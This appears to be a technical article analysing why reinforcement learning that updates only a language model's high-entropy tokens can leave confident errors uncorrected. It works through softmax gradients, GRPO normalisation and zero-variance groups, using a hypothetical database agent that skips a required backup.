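# Blind spots when reinforcement learning updates only a language model's uncertain decisions

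## How the training works and what it means to update only uncertain tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve large language models at mathematics, programming and operating other software. The usual algorithms adjust the model at every word of every attempt. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed adjusting it only, or mostly, at the words where the model was unsure what to write next.

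In principle, a method that updates only uncertain tokens skips the model's confident mistakes, including harmful ones. It is harder to say whether those mistakes survive training, because that depends on how much the ordinary method would have corrected them, whether the model ever tries anything better, and how much an update at one token affects the model's choices at others.

### From probabilities to an update

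A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a number $z_j$, the logit, for every token $j$ in its vocabulary, which can hold more than a hundred thousand entries. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The software samples one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next position.

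An agent, meaning a language model that issues commands to other software, might have the job of upgrading a customer database. Its instructions require it to make a backup copy first. Just before the upgrade, it must write either `backup` or `upgrade`, each a single token. It gives `upgrade` a probability of 99% and `backup` 1%, so it almost always makes the wrong choice, with hardly any uncertainty. It does everything else correctly.

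Training begins by sampling several complete responses, or rollouts, from the model for each prompt. For an agent, a rollout is the whole series of commands. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program then checks the outcome. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes typical checks, in which a rule compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler runs a program against prepared test cases. For the database agent, the checker could award 1 if it finds a backup copy at the end and 0 if not.

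A widely used algorithm for turning such scores into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares the $G$ rollouts for one prompt with each other. A rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

so a positive advantage means better than the group's average and a negative one means worse. DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 rollouts per question. If one of 16 database rollouts makes the backup, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242. The successful rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollout and lowers the probability of those in the failures.

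Standard GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. In a derivation of 3,000 tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the step that decides the argument. This is noisy but can still work, because wording that successes and failures share gets pushed both ways and the pushes largely cancel, whereas a token that occurs only in the success, such as `backup`, is only pushed up. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which requires training a second model to score each step of the reasoning. Using uncertainty to distinguish tokens avoids that extra training, since the probabilities are already available.

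### Token entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty at a position $t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms and only two candidate tokens, it takes these values:

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Token entropy |
|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.693 |
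| 70:30 | 0.611 |
| 90:10 | 0.325 |
| 99:1 | 0.056 |

The database agent is in the last row, which is not extreme for ordinary text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which corresponds to a two-way choice more lopsided than 99.8 to 0.2. A fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60:40 choice. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. Those with the lowest were word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas.

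The entropy at a position does not depend on which token the software draws there. When the database agent writes `backup`, which had a probability of only 1%, the entropy at that position is still 0.056.

Entropy also measures how spread out the probabilities are, which is not quite the same as how close the decision is. Liu and colleagues describe a case with one clear favourite and many unlikely tokens. If the favourite has 90% and a thousand others share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is 1.02, higher than for a coin toss between two tokens, so some fairly confident choices count as uncertain. But if the favourite has 99%, entropy cannot rise above about 0.17, even when the last 1% is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens.

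### The high-entropy mask

Leaving out some technical limits on the size of a step, the quantity that training maximizes is a sum over all tokens of all rollouts. Each term is the advantage $A_i$ times a ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, the probability of the token under the weights now in training divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A high-entropy mask puts a switch in front of each term:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \mathbb{1}\left[H_{i,t}\ge\tau\right]\,\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

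Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ and $N$ is the total number of tokens. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for tokens whose entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 for the rest, which contribute nothing to the update, whatever their advantage. Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ separately for each batch so that only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy reach it.

A threshold of this kind is relative to the entropy of the other tokens. If it fell at 0.672, as in the sample from Qwen3-8B, the mask would discard a 70:30 choice between two tokens, which few people would call confident. But the threshold also falls as a model grows more certain overall. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a quantile for this reason, computed separately for each response, because a fixed cut-off would select fewer and fewer tokens as entropy declined during training.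 Neither version guarantees that the tokens selected for updating will include any particular error.

Masking is optional and not the normal practice. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a public training library, lists it as a setting that keeps all tokens by default, and the company's *Paper Index* gives a recipe that keeps only the most uncertain 20%. Other methods reweight tokens without excluding any, and they treat confident tokens quite differently from one another. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the advantage where entropy is above the group's average and shrinks it where entropy is below, but with the chosen settings every token keeps at least nine tenths of its advantage. Liu and colleagues replace entropy with the gap between the two most probable tokens. Tokens with a small gap get most of the credit in a successful rollout,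 while confident tokens get most of the penalty in a rollout with a negative advantage. The concern about confident mistakes therefore applies fully only to a hard mask, and hardly at all to some of the reweighting methods.

### Entropy, confidence in an answer, and being right

The mask depends only on the entropy at each token, which can be high when the model is confident in its final answer and low when it isn't. A model may be uncertain between "so" and "thus" a hundred times in a solution and still reach the same final number in every rollout. It may also write almost every token with near certainty after a single uncertain choice near the start, but reach different answers depending on that choice.

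Neither kind of confidence is the same as being right, though there is some connection. *REWIND* (2026) compares repeated answers to problems from MATH500, a standard set of mathematics questions. On 88% of the questions that had both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones had higher average token entropy. As a way to pick out wrong answers, average entropy scored 0.746 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a much weaker connection when they compared right and wrong responses to the same question on harder material, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For four of their five models, an entropy-based score was about as good as guessing or worse. The score was better at showing which questions a model tended to get right. They also found that models are more certain about digits, punctuation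 and the later pieces of a split word, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

With agents, even the direction of the link between entropy and errors can change. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran one model under several agent programs, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools. Wrong runs formed a long low-entropy tail under one program but had higher entropy than right runs under another. All of these figures are averages over whole responses, so we can learn little from them about the entropy at the particular token where a response went wrong, which is the value a mask acts on.

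The table shows the four cases possible at a single token, using the database agent with a threshold of 0.672. In the uncertain cases, the agent splits its probability 55:45.

| Case | Probabilities | Token drawn | Entropy | Under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, right | `backup` 55%, `upgrade` 45% | `backup` | 0.688 | Update applies |
| Uncertain, wrong | `backup` 55%, `upgrade` 45% | `upgrade` | 0.688 | Update applies |
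| Confident, right | `backup` 99%, `upgrade` 1% | `backup` | 0.056 | No update |
| Confident, wrong | `backup` 1%, `upgrade` 99% | `upgrade` | 0.056 | No update |

The last two rows have the same entropy because the formula uses only the list of probabilities, not which token has which probability. Swapping the 99% and the 1% turns a sound agent into a dangerous one without changing $H_t$, so no entropy threshold can separate the two. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger teacher. They show that any score that is zero at zero entropy and never falls as entropy rises gives almost no weight to tokens where the smaller model is confident and the teacher strongly disagrees. In what follows, a confident error is a wrong or harmful output to which the model gives most of its probability.

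Defenders of the mask can cite a bound proved by He et al., which shows that a token's entropy is an upper limit on how far, on average, learning the final reward would shift the probabilities at that token. They conclude that confident tokens, which they describe as syntax, routine algebra and common suffixes, have little room for correction. That is surely right for most tokens. But the average is taken over rollouts from the current model, and in the database case 99 out of 100 of those contain the wrong command. The rare success would shift the probability of `backup` from 1% to 100%, but it counts for little in the average because it is rare. Correcting that token would still turn an agent that fails 99 times in 100 into one that does not fail.

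### Three ways for an error to escape correction

The mask can exclude the tokens that contain the error from the update. In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, one made the backup, and its advantage of +3.87 would ordinarily raise the probability of `backup`. But the entropy at that position is only 0.056 in all 16 rollouts, so the mask multiplies all 16 terms by zero, removing both the reward for the right command and the penalty on the 15 wrong ones.

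Even without a mask, training can fail to correct an error at a confident token, because the update there tends to be very small. In that case, the mask only removes an update that was already close to zero.

Or the model may never try anything better. If each rollout has a 1% chance of making the backup, 16 rollouts will all leave it out about 85% of the time ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$). Every reward is then 0, and, as *RePO* (2025) notes of GRPO, identical rewards make every advantage zero. The model learns nothing from the prompt, at its uncertain tokens or anywhere else. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the absence of any correct rollout a critical challenge on hard problems. It also mentions that DAPO, the refinement of GRPO on which Wang and colleagues built their mask, filters out such prompts. Hugging Face's trainer logs how many samples belong to these zero-variance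 groups.

The mask causes only the first of these. To blame the mask for a surviving error, one would have to show that the same training without the mask would have removed it. Finding confident mistakes after masked training is not enough, because unmasked training may leave them too.

A masked token's probability can still change during training. The same weights produce every token, so an update at one position can alter the probabilities at another, an effect known as parameter sharing. Training can also correct a masked decision by changing the text that comes before it. Suppose the database agent writes some reasoning before each command and is unsure whether to begin with "now" or "wait". If the rollouts that begin with "wait" more often go on to reread the instructions and make the backup, training will favour "wait", which is uncertain enough to pass the mask. The agent would then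 reach the critical step with different preceding text, and might no longer give `upgrade` a 99% probability.

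## Why confident errors get small updates even without a mask

Ordinary reinforcement learning does update the token where the database agent writes `upgrade` with 99% probability, but usually only slightly, because of how the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A mask can only remove as much correction as that update would have made.

### The gradient at a single token

Suppose the software drew token $c$ at some position. At temperature 1, the logarithm of its probability, which training pushes up or down, is

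$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to any logit $z_j$ leaves two parts. The first term gives 1 if $j$ is the drawn token and 0 if it isn't. The second gives $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j=c] - p_j$$

The gradient is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the drawn token and a 0 for every other token, minus the vector of token probabilities. The update multiplies it by the advantage and the learning rate. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, tabulates the change in the drawn token's logit. Before scaling by the learning rate, the change is 0.9 times the advantage if the token had a probability of 10%, 0.5 times at 50% and 0.1 times at 90%. The other logits move the opposite way, each in proportion to its token's probability, and all the changes add up to zero.

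The database agent's probabilities are 0.99 for `upgrade` and 0.01 for `backup`. If it writes `upgrade`, the gradient is $(1,0)-(0.99,0.01)=(0.01,-0.01)$. If it writes `backup`, the gradient is $(0,1)-(0.99,0.01)=(-0.99,0.99)$, which is 99 times as long. The token entropy is 0.056 either way.

The squared length of the gradient is the sum of its squared entries:

$$(1-p_c)^2+\sum_{j\neq c}p_j^2 \;=\; 1-2p_c+\sum_j p_j^2$$

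To get the average over many draws, weight each possible $c$ by its probability:

$$\sum_c p_c\Big(1-2p_c+\sum_j p_j^2\Big) = 1-2\sum_j p_j^2+\sum_j p_j^2 = 1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this as the first proposition in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, a ByteDance paper about training agents. The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. Its negative logarithm is the Rényi-2 entropy, $H_2=-\log\sum_j p_j^2$, a relative of ordinary entropy, so the average squared length also equals $1-e^{-H_2}$. That average is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens, 0.0198 for a 99:1 choice, and zero when one token has all the probability.

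Li regards this as useful self-regulation, in which a model makes large adjustments while it is unsure and smaller ones once it is confident. *Harnessing Uncertainty* treats it as a defect that slows learning on confident steps. The formula does not account for whether the favoured token is right, so the effect stabilises bad habits as well as good ones.

### How closely entropy tracks the gradient

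A high-entropy mask uses ordinary entropy, $H$, rather than $H_2$. Since $H_2$ is never larger than $H$, the average squared gradient is at most $1-e^{-H}$, so low entropy ensures a small gradient on average. About half of Qwen3-8B's tokens had entropy below 0.01, where this bound is less than 0.01.

High entropy does not ensure a large gradient. The earlier example of a 90% favourite with a thousand alternatives has an entropy of 1.02 but an average squared gradient of only 0.19. A 70:30 choice has an entropy of 0.611 and an average squared gradient of 0.42. An entropy threshold of 0.672 would keep the first position and discard the second, even though the second has the larger gradient.

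Measurements in real models broadly agree with the formula. In *GMTS*, Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) stopped a training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model after 100 steps and computed the gradient for every token of two answers to one question. On logarithmic axes, entropy and the length of the log-probability gradient formed nearly a straight line. The link weakened once they included the advantage, because tokens with the same entropy got quite different updates depending on which answer they belonged to. Some low-entropy tokens had larger updates than high-entropy ones.

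Lv and colleagues also prove that, as the drawn token's probability approaches 1, the ratio of the logarithm of the gradient's length to the logarithm of the entropy approaches 1. This result applies when the agent writes `upgrade`, but not when it writes `backup`, where the gradient is close to the largest a softmax can produce even though the entropy is low. Draws like `backup` are rare, so they hardly show in a plot of typical tokens.

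The same pattern holds in the layers below the logits. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions about the layers, the size of the gradient reaching any layer from one token lies between two multiples of $1-p_c$. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, the size of the gradient over all the weights was also roughly proportional to $1-p_c$.

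### How long a confident error lasts

A small update might not matter if training repeats it often enough. In the simplest case, the model chooses between two options at a single position and gets a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability of the wrong option. The mean reward is then $1-p$. With this mean as the baseline, the right option has an advantage of $1-(1-p)=p$ and the wrong option has an advantage of $-(1-p)$.

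The average push on an option's logit is its probability times its advantage. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof, which averages the gradient formula above and uses the fact that the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero. Here the push is $(1-p)\times p$ on the right option's logit and $-p(1-p)$ on the wrong one's. Both pushes have size 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, which is about 25 times smaller.

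To turn this into a time, let $d$ be the gap between the two logits, so that $d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each logit moves by $p(1-p)$ per unit of time, in opposite directions, so the gap closes at twice that rate. Writing $p(1-p)$ in terms of $d$ gives

$$\frac{dd}{dt}=-2p(1-p)=-\frac{1}{1+\cosh d}$$

The time to go from a starting gap $d_0$ to zero, where the choice is 50:50, is then

$$t=\int_0^{d_0}(1+\cosh x)\,dx=d_0+\sinh d_0$$

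For $p=0.99$, the gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ and $\sinh 4.6$ is about 49.5, so the correction takes about 54 units of time, where one unit is the time a constant push of 1 would take to move a logit by 1. The correction takes 6.6 units starting from 90% and 506 starting from 99.9%. For very confident errors, the hyperbolic sine is much larger than the gap, and the time is close to half the reciprocal of the right option's starting probability. Each extra nine in the model's confidence therefore makes the correction take about ten times as long.

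However, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that exact gradient steps of this kind always reach the best option eventually if each situation has its own adjustable logits. After $t$ steps, the expected reward is within $1/(c^2t)$ of the best possible, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. A hard mask makes the direct push zero while the position is below the threshold, so the correction never happens if the position stays there and nothing else moves its logits.

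Learning from rewards doesn't have to be this slow, because the slowness comes from this particular gradient. *Natural* gradients measure a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the factor of $p$ then drops out, and each logit moves by its advantage alone. In the two-option case, the gap between the logits closes at a constant rate of 1, so an error at 99% takes 4.6 units of time to reach 50:50 and one at 99.9% takes 6.9.

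### When partial credit strengthens the error

With more than two options, training can temporarily make a confident error worse. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. It happens when the favoured option is wrong but better than some alternatives, which pull the mean reward below the favoured option's reward.

Suppose the database checker gives half a point for an upgrade without a backup and nothing for a failed upgrade. The agent gives `backup` a probability of 1%, `upgrade` 94%, and a third command, `reset`, which makes the upgrade fail, 5%. The mean reward is $0.01\times1+0.94\times0.5=0.48$, so `upgrade` has a positive advantage of 0.02. The push on its logit is $0.94\times0.02=0.0188$, while the push on `backup` is only $0.01\times0.52=0.0052$. The gap between `upgrade` and `backup` keeps growing until the probability of `reset`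 is close to zero. A high-entropy mask would also block this harmful push, since the entropy at this position is about 0.25.

Training can also create a confident error that it is then slow to correct. Mei and colleagues simulated three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% probability on the worst. With 5% on the best option and 1% on the second-best, training found the best one quickly. With those two probabilities swapped, it first moved towards the second-best option, and Mei and Osband report that it then needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. This can also happen with a checker that awards only 0 or 1, because a token's expected reward depends on what the model writes afterwards and may lie anywhere between the two.

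### What GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes

The calculation so far subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that, for a very large group of rollouts, GRPO's expected gradient is the gradient of the success probability divided by this number. The push on each logit in the two-option case becomes

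$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

An error at 99% confidence now gets a push of 0.0995. An even choice gets 0.5, which is about 5 times as large instead of 25 times. Solving for the time as before gives $t=2\sinh(d_0/2)$.

| Probability of the wrong option | Push, mean baseline only | Time to 50:50 | Push, GRPO | Time to 50:50, GRPO | Time to 50:50, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
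| 90% | 0.09 | 6.6 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 54 | 0.0995 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 506 | 0.032 | 32 | 6.9 |

Comparisons along a row are a little unfair, because a developer could speed up any of these methods by raising the learning rate. The growth down each column is more informative. Going from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the time by 76 with a mean baseline and by 12 with GRPO.

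Real groups are small, which removes part of this benefit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for $G$ rollouts of which $k$ succeed. It is the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With 16 rollouts and a 1% chance of success, averaging this multiplier over $k$ gives an expected push of 0.037, little more than a third of the large-group value, largely because most such groups contain no success. An even choice then gets about 13 times as large a push as the confident error. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt the model solves 5% of the time needs 69 rollouts to get 95% of the large-group update, whereas an even choice needs 11.

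They also estimated the effect across a real range of difficulties, using solve rates for 215,608 problems in a public mathematics collection. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the easiest and hardest problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable logit, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while a variant without the division stalled on them.

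But GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales all of a prompt's advantages equally, and it helps correct a confident token only when that token is what makes success rare. If the agent succeeds on 1% of rollouts, GRPO multiplies the advantages by about ten. If other, uncertain decisions split the rollouts evenly between success and failure, the standard deviation is 0.5 and GRPO only doubles the advantages. The division therefore does little extra to correct a confident mistake that somewhat lowers the success rate in a task with many other ways to fail.

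### One sample in a hundred does most of the correcting

The average push of 0.0099 on a 99% error comes from two kinds of sample, one of which contributes far more than the other. The table shows each kind's contribution for the database agent, with a mean baseline and a reward of 1 for a backup and 0 otherwise.

| Token drawn | How often | Advantage | Push on the logit of `backup` | Share of the average push |
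|---|---|---|---|---|
| `backup` | 1% | +0.99 | 0.9801 | 99% |
| `upgrade` | 99% | −0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |

A single rollout that writes `backup` moves the logit about 10,000 times as far as one that writes `upgrade`, because its advantage and its gradient are each 99 times as large. In general, the share of the correction that comes from the right option equals the probability of the wrong one, so the more confident the error, the more its correction depends on rare successes. GRPO's division leaves these shares unchanged because it scales both contributions by the same factor.

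*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantages give successes and failures equal total weight. At a 1% success rate, each success gets +9.95 and each failure gets −0.10, but failures are 99 times as common. Even so, penalties for `upgrade` provide less than half of the correction, because the softmax gradient is small for a token that the model already expected.

With many wrong options, penalties are even less informative. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) analyses a single choice among many options, only one of which is right. The gradient from a correct sample points exactly in the direction that improves expected reward. When the right option is improbable, the gradient from an incorrect sample is almost at right angles to that direction, so it mostly moves probability among the wrong options.

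The rare success is therefore the most valuable sample to keep, but a high-entropy mask discards it. The entropy is the same whichever token is drawn, so the mask sets both rows of the table to zero.

A rule based on the drawn token would behave differently, even if it discarded just as much. Osband scores each sample by its advantage times its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the drawn token's probability. In the example, `backup` scores $0.99\times4.61=4.56$ and `upgrade` scores about −0.0001. On a handwritten-digit recognition task, keeping only the 3% of samples with the highest scores trained a small network faster than using all of them. The rule skips confident mistakes themselves, so it relies on the model occasionally trying the right answer. It can also favor bad gambles, because a poor option that occasionally yields a large reward can score as highly as a good option the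 model has just found.

### What a mask at 0.672 removes

What the threshold of 0.672 for Qwen3-8B means depends on the base of the logarithm, which Wang and colleagues do not state. They almost certainly used the natural logarithm, the default in machine-learning software. For two options, the equation

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)=0.672$$

has the solution $p\approx0.60$. A mask at this threshold therefore excludes every two-way choice more lopsided than about 60:40. If the logarithm were to base 2, the limit would be about 82:18, and the database agent's error would still be far outside it.

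The mask discards many sizeable updates. With a mean baseline, a 60:40 choice gets a push of 0.24, which is 96% of the maximum. A 70:30 choice gets 0.21 and a 90:10 choice gets 0.09. The argument that confident tokens get almost no update even without a mask holds well at 99% and above, but it is weak between 60% and 90%, where the ordinary method would correct an error within a few units of time.

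For an error that starts at 99%, the mask blocks nearly the whole correction. Going from 99% to 60% takes about 53 of the 54 units, all while the model's uncertainty is below the threshold. Going from 60% to an even split takes less than one unit. Direct training can therefore complete the correction quickly, but only if some other influence first makes the model uncertain.

The 60:40 limit changes from batch to batch because the threshold does. If a batch had so few uncertain tokens that its most uncertain fifth began at 0.3, a 90:10 choice would pass. A 99:1 choice would pass only if the threshold fell to 0.056.

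Real decisions also usually depend on more than one token, and an agent might drift towards a mistake over a whole sentence. Suppose ten tokens in a row each have a 95% chance of continuing towards `upgrade` and a 5% chance of turning towards `backup`. The agent then upgrades without a backup about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$), so the decision as a whole is uncertain. But each token has an entropy of only 0.20, so the mask removes all ten. Conversely, if the agent has settled on a decision and is unsure only how to phrase it, the mask allows updates to the phrasing but not to the decision.

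*Harnessing Uncertainty* has some evidence that tokens are the wrong unit for judging confidence in agents. It compared the average entropy of more than 9,000 steps in a simulated household before and after reinforcement learning, where a step is one round of reasoning followed by an action. Entropy changed substantially even in steps where it started low, whereas earlier work on single tokens had found changes mainly in the uncertain ones. A change in entropy doesn't show whether a step got better, but it does suggest that ordinary training can alter an action that the model initially takes with confidence.

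### What changes when positions share weights

All of these calculations treat the logits at one position as if training could set them independently, but a language model computes them from weights that every other position also uses. The gradient formula gives the change that one token's update would make to its own logits if it were the only update. The actual change combines updates from hundreds of thousands of tokens. Practical optimizers also rescale the steps for individual weights, so the times above are useful for comparing errors but cannot be converted into a number of training steps. Clipping and repeated updates on the same rollouts change the figures further.

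Yang and colleagues measured this interference in logic-puzzle runs. When they updated the model using only tokens sampled with probability below 25%, the probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more than when they used only the tokens above 75%. This is good evidence that a confident token's probability can still change when that token is left out of the update.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that changes made through shared weights correct mistakes. When Yang and colleagues updated all tokens together, confident tokens moved a good deal, but often in the wrong direction. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely, yet slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 75% did. The experiment also selects tokens by probability rather than entropy, so it would keep a rare `backup` in the update that a high-entropy mask would drop.

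Mei and Osband tested whether confident errors also persist in a network with shared weights. They first trained a small image classifier to give the same wrong digit for every picture, for between one and 10,000 steps. Then they trained it for 10,000 steps with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The longer the network had been trained on the wrong answer, the more errors remained at the end. Because the experiment used no mask, this result supports the view that some confident errors would also survive ordinary training, at least for a long time. With a method that gives more weight to surprising successes, the network recovered about equally well from every starting point.

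Sharing weights can also make selective updates go wrong in ways they wouldn't if positions were independent. Mei and Osband construct an example with two equally common situations and one weight that sets the probability of a risky action in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in the other. The ordinary gradient reduces its probability towards zero. A rule that keeps only updates with a positive advantage drops the penalty for the loss, and training settles with the risky action at a probability of one in eleven. An entropy mask selects updates by a different criterion, so its effect can't be predicted from this example, but the example does show that the remaining updates don't always make up for the removed ones.

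## When every sampled response fails in the same way

Even the small updates calculated so far require at least one rollout to earn a different reward from the others. When the model is confident in an error, its rollouts for the prompt often all repeat that error and earn the same reward.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all 16 database rollouts skip the backup, GRPO subtracts a mean of 0 from rewards of 0, so every advantage is 0. Every advantage is also 0 if all 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1, for example because the checker tests only whether the upgrade worked. The original GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' token probabilities. This penalty still applies when all rewards are equal, but it pulls the model towards the reference copy, which may well skip the backup too.

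More rollouts make a zero-variance group less likely, but the number needed grows about tenfold with each extra nine in the agent's confidence.

| Probability of skipping the backup | Chance that all 16 rollouts skip it | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | 5 |
| 90% | 19% | 29 |
| 99% | 85% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2,995 |

At 99% confidence, about one visit to the prompt in seven will still include a backup, so training could still correct the error if the prompt comes up repeatedly.

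A group can also have mixed rewards and still provide no information about the backup. Suppose the checker gives half a point for a working upgrade without a backup, and an unrelated later mistake ruins half of the 16 upgrades. Eight rollouts then have an advantage of +1 and eight have −1. If all 16 write `upgrade` after the same text, the gradient at that token is identical in each, so the 16 updates add up to zero once weighted by their advantages. Because GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group, the same happens wherever all the rollouts make the same choice after the same text. If the preceding text differs, the updates may not cancel exactly, but the remainder reflects the later mistake, not the missing backup.

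### Small reward differences mean small gradients

The signal fades gradually as rewards become more alike. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound on the gradient for a single prompt $x$. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible responses. Then

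$$\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the logits react to a change in the weights.

A short argument shows why a bound of this kind must hold. The gradient is an average, over responses $y$, of $(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log p(y)$. At each token, the one-hot vector minus the softmax probabilities has length at most $\sqrt2$, so over $L$ tokens the second factor is at most $\sqrt2\,L\gamma$. The average absolute value of $r(y)-V$ is at most $\sigma$. The gradient is therefore no larger than $\sqrt2\,L\gamma\sigma$, which for the database agent is about one-ninth of the published bound.

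The bound holds whether the expected reward is good or bad, and it doesn't require the model to be certain about its wording. A model might phrase a wrong answer in thousands of ways, with high entropy at many tokens, and receive a reward of 0 for all of them. A high-entropy mask would keep those tokens, but their advantages would be zero.

Razin and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to have trouble when developers try to reverse an existing behavior, or when a task looks unlike the text the model learned from. In both cases, the model may give appreciable probability only to responses that earn about the same poor reward. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains the model to reproduce example answers, which supply the right response even if the model would never write it. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning needs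 time of at least the order of $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training needs only the order of $\ln(1/\sigma)$. For the database agent, $1/\sigma^2$ is about 101 and $\ln(1/\sigma)$ is about 2.3.

They tested the prediction on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts whose sampled responses earned low rewards that hardly varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. Reinforcement learning barely improved rewards on prompts with little initial spread, whereas supervised training changed rewards more evenly across prompts.

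Unlucky sampling could have produced the same pattern, so Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the exact expected gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the model had not learned to give the rewarded label. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. The task is close to reversing a learned behaviour, but the experiments used image and text classifiers and didn't test an agent's habits.

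On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate, raising the temperature and adding an entropy bonus each lowered it. Supervised training beforehand raised the final reward to 0.537. A shorter round of supervised training, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, still led to 96% of that reward.

These experiments predate GRPO's use on large reasoning models. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and in very large groups this cancels the factor $\sigma$ in the bound. But when all 16 responses in a group get the same reward, there is no difference for the division to enlarge.

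### Discarding uniform groups

Some training systems drop zero-variance groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a widely used version called dynamic sampling. The system draws 16 responses per prompt, discards every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. This was meant to make training more efficient, because a growing share of prompts had only right answers as training went on, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. Adding dynamic sampling to the system's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

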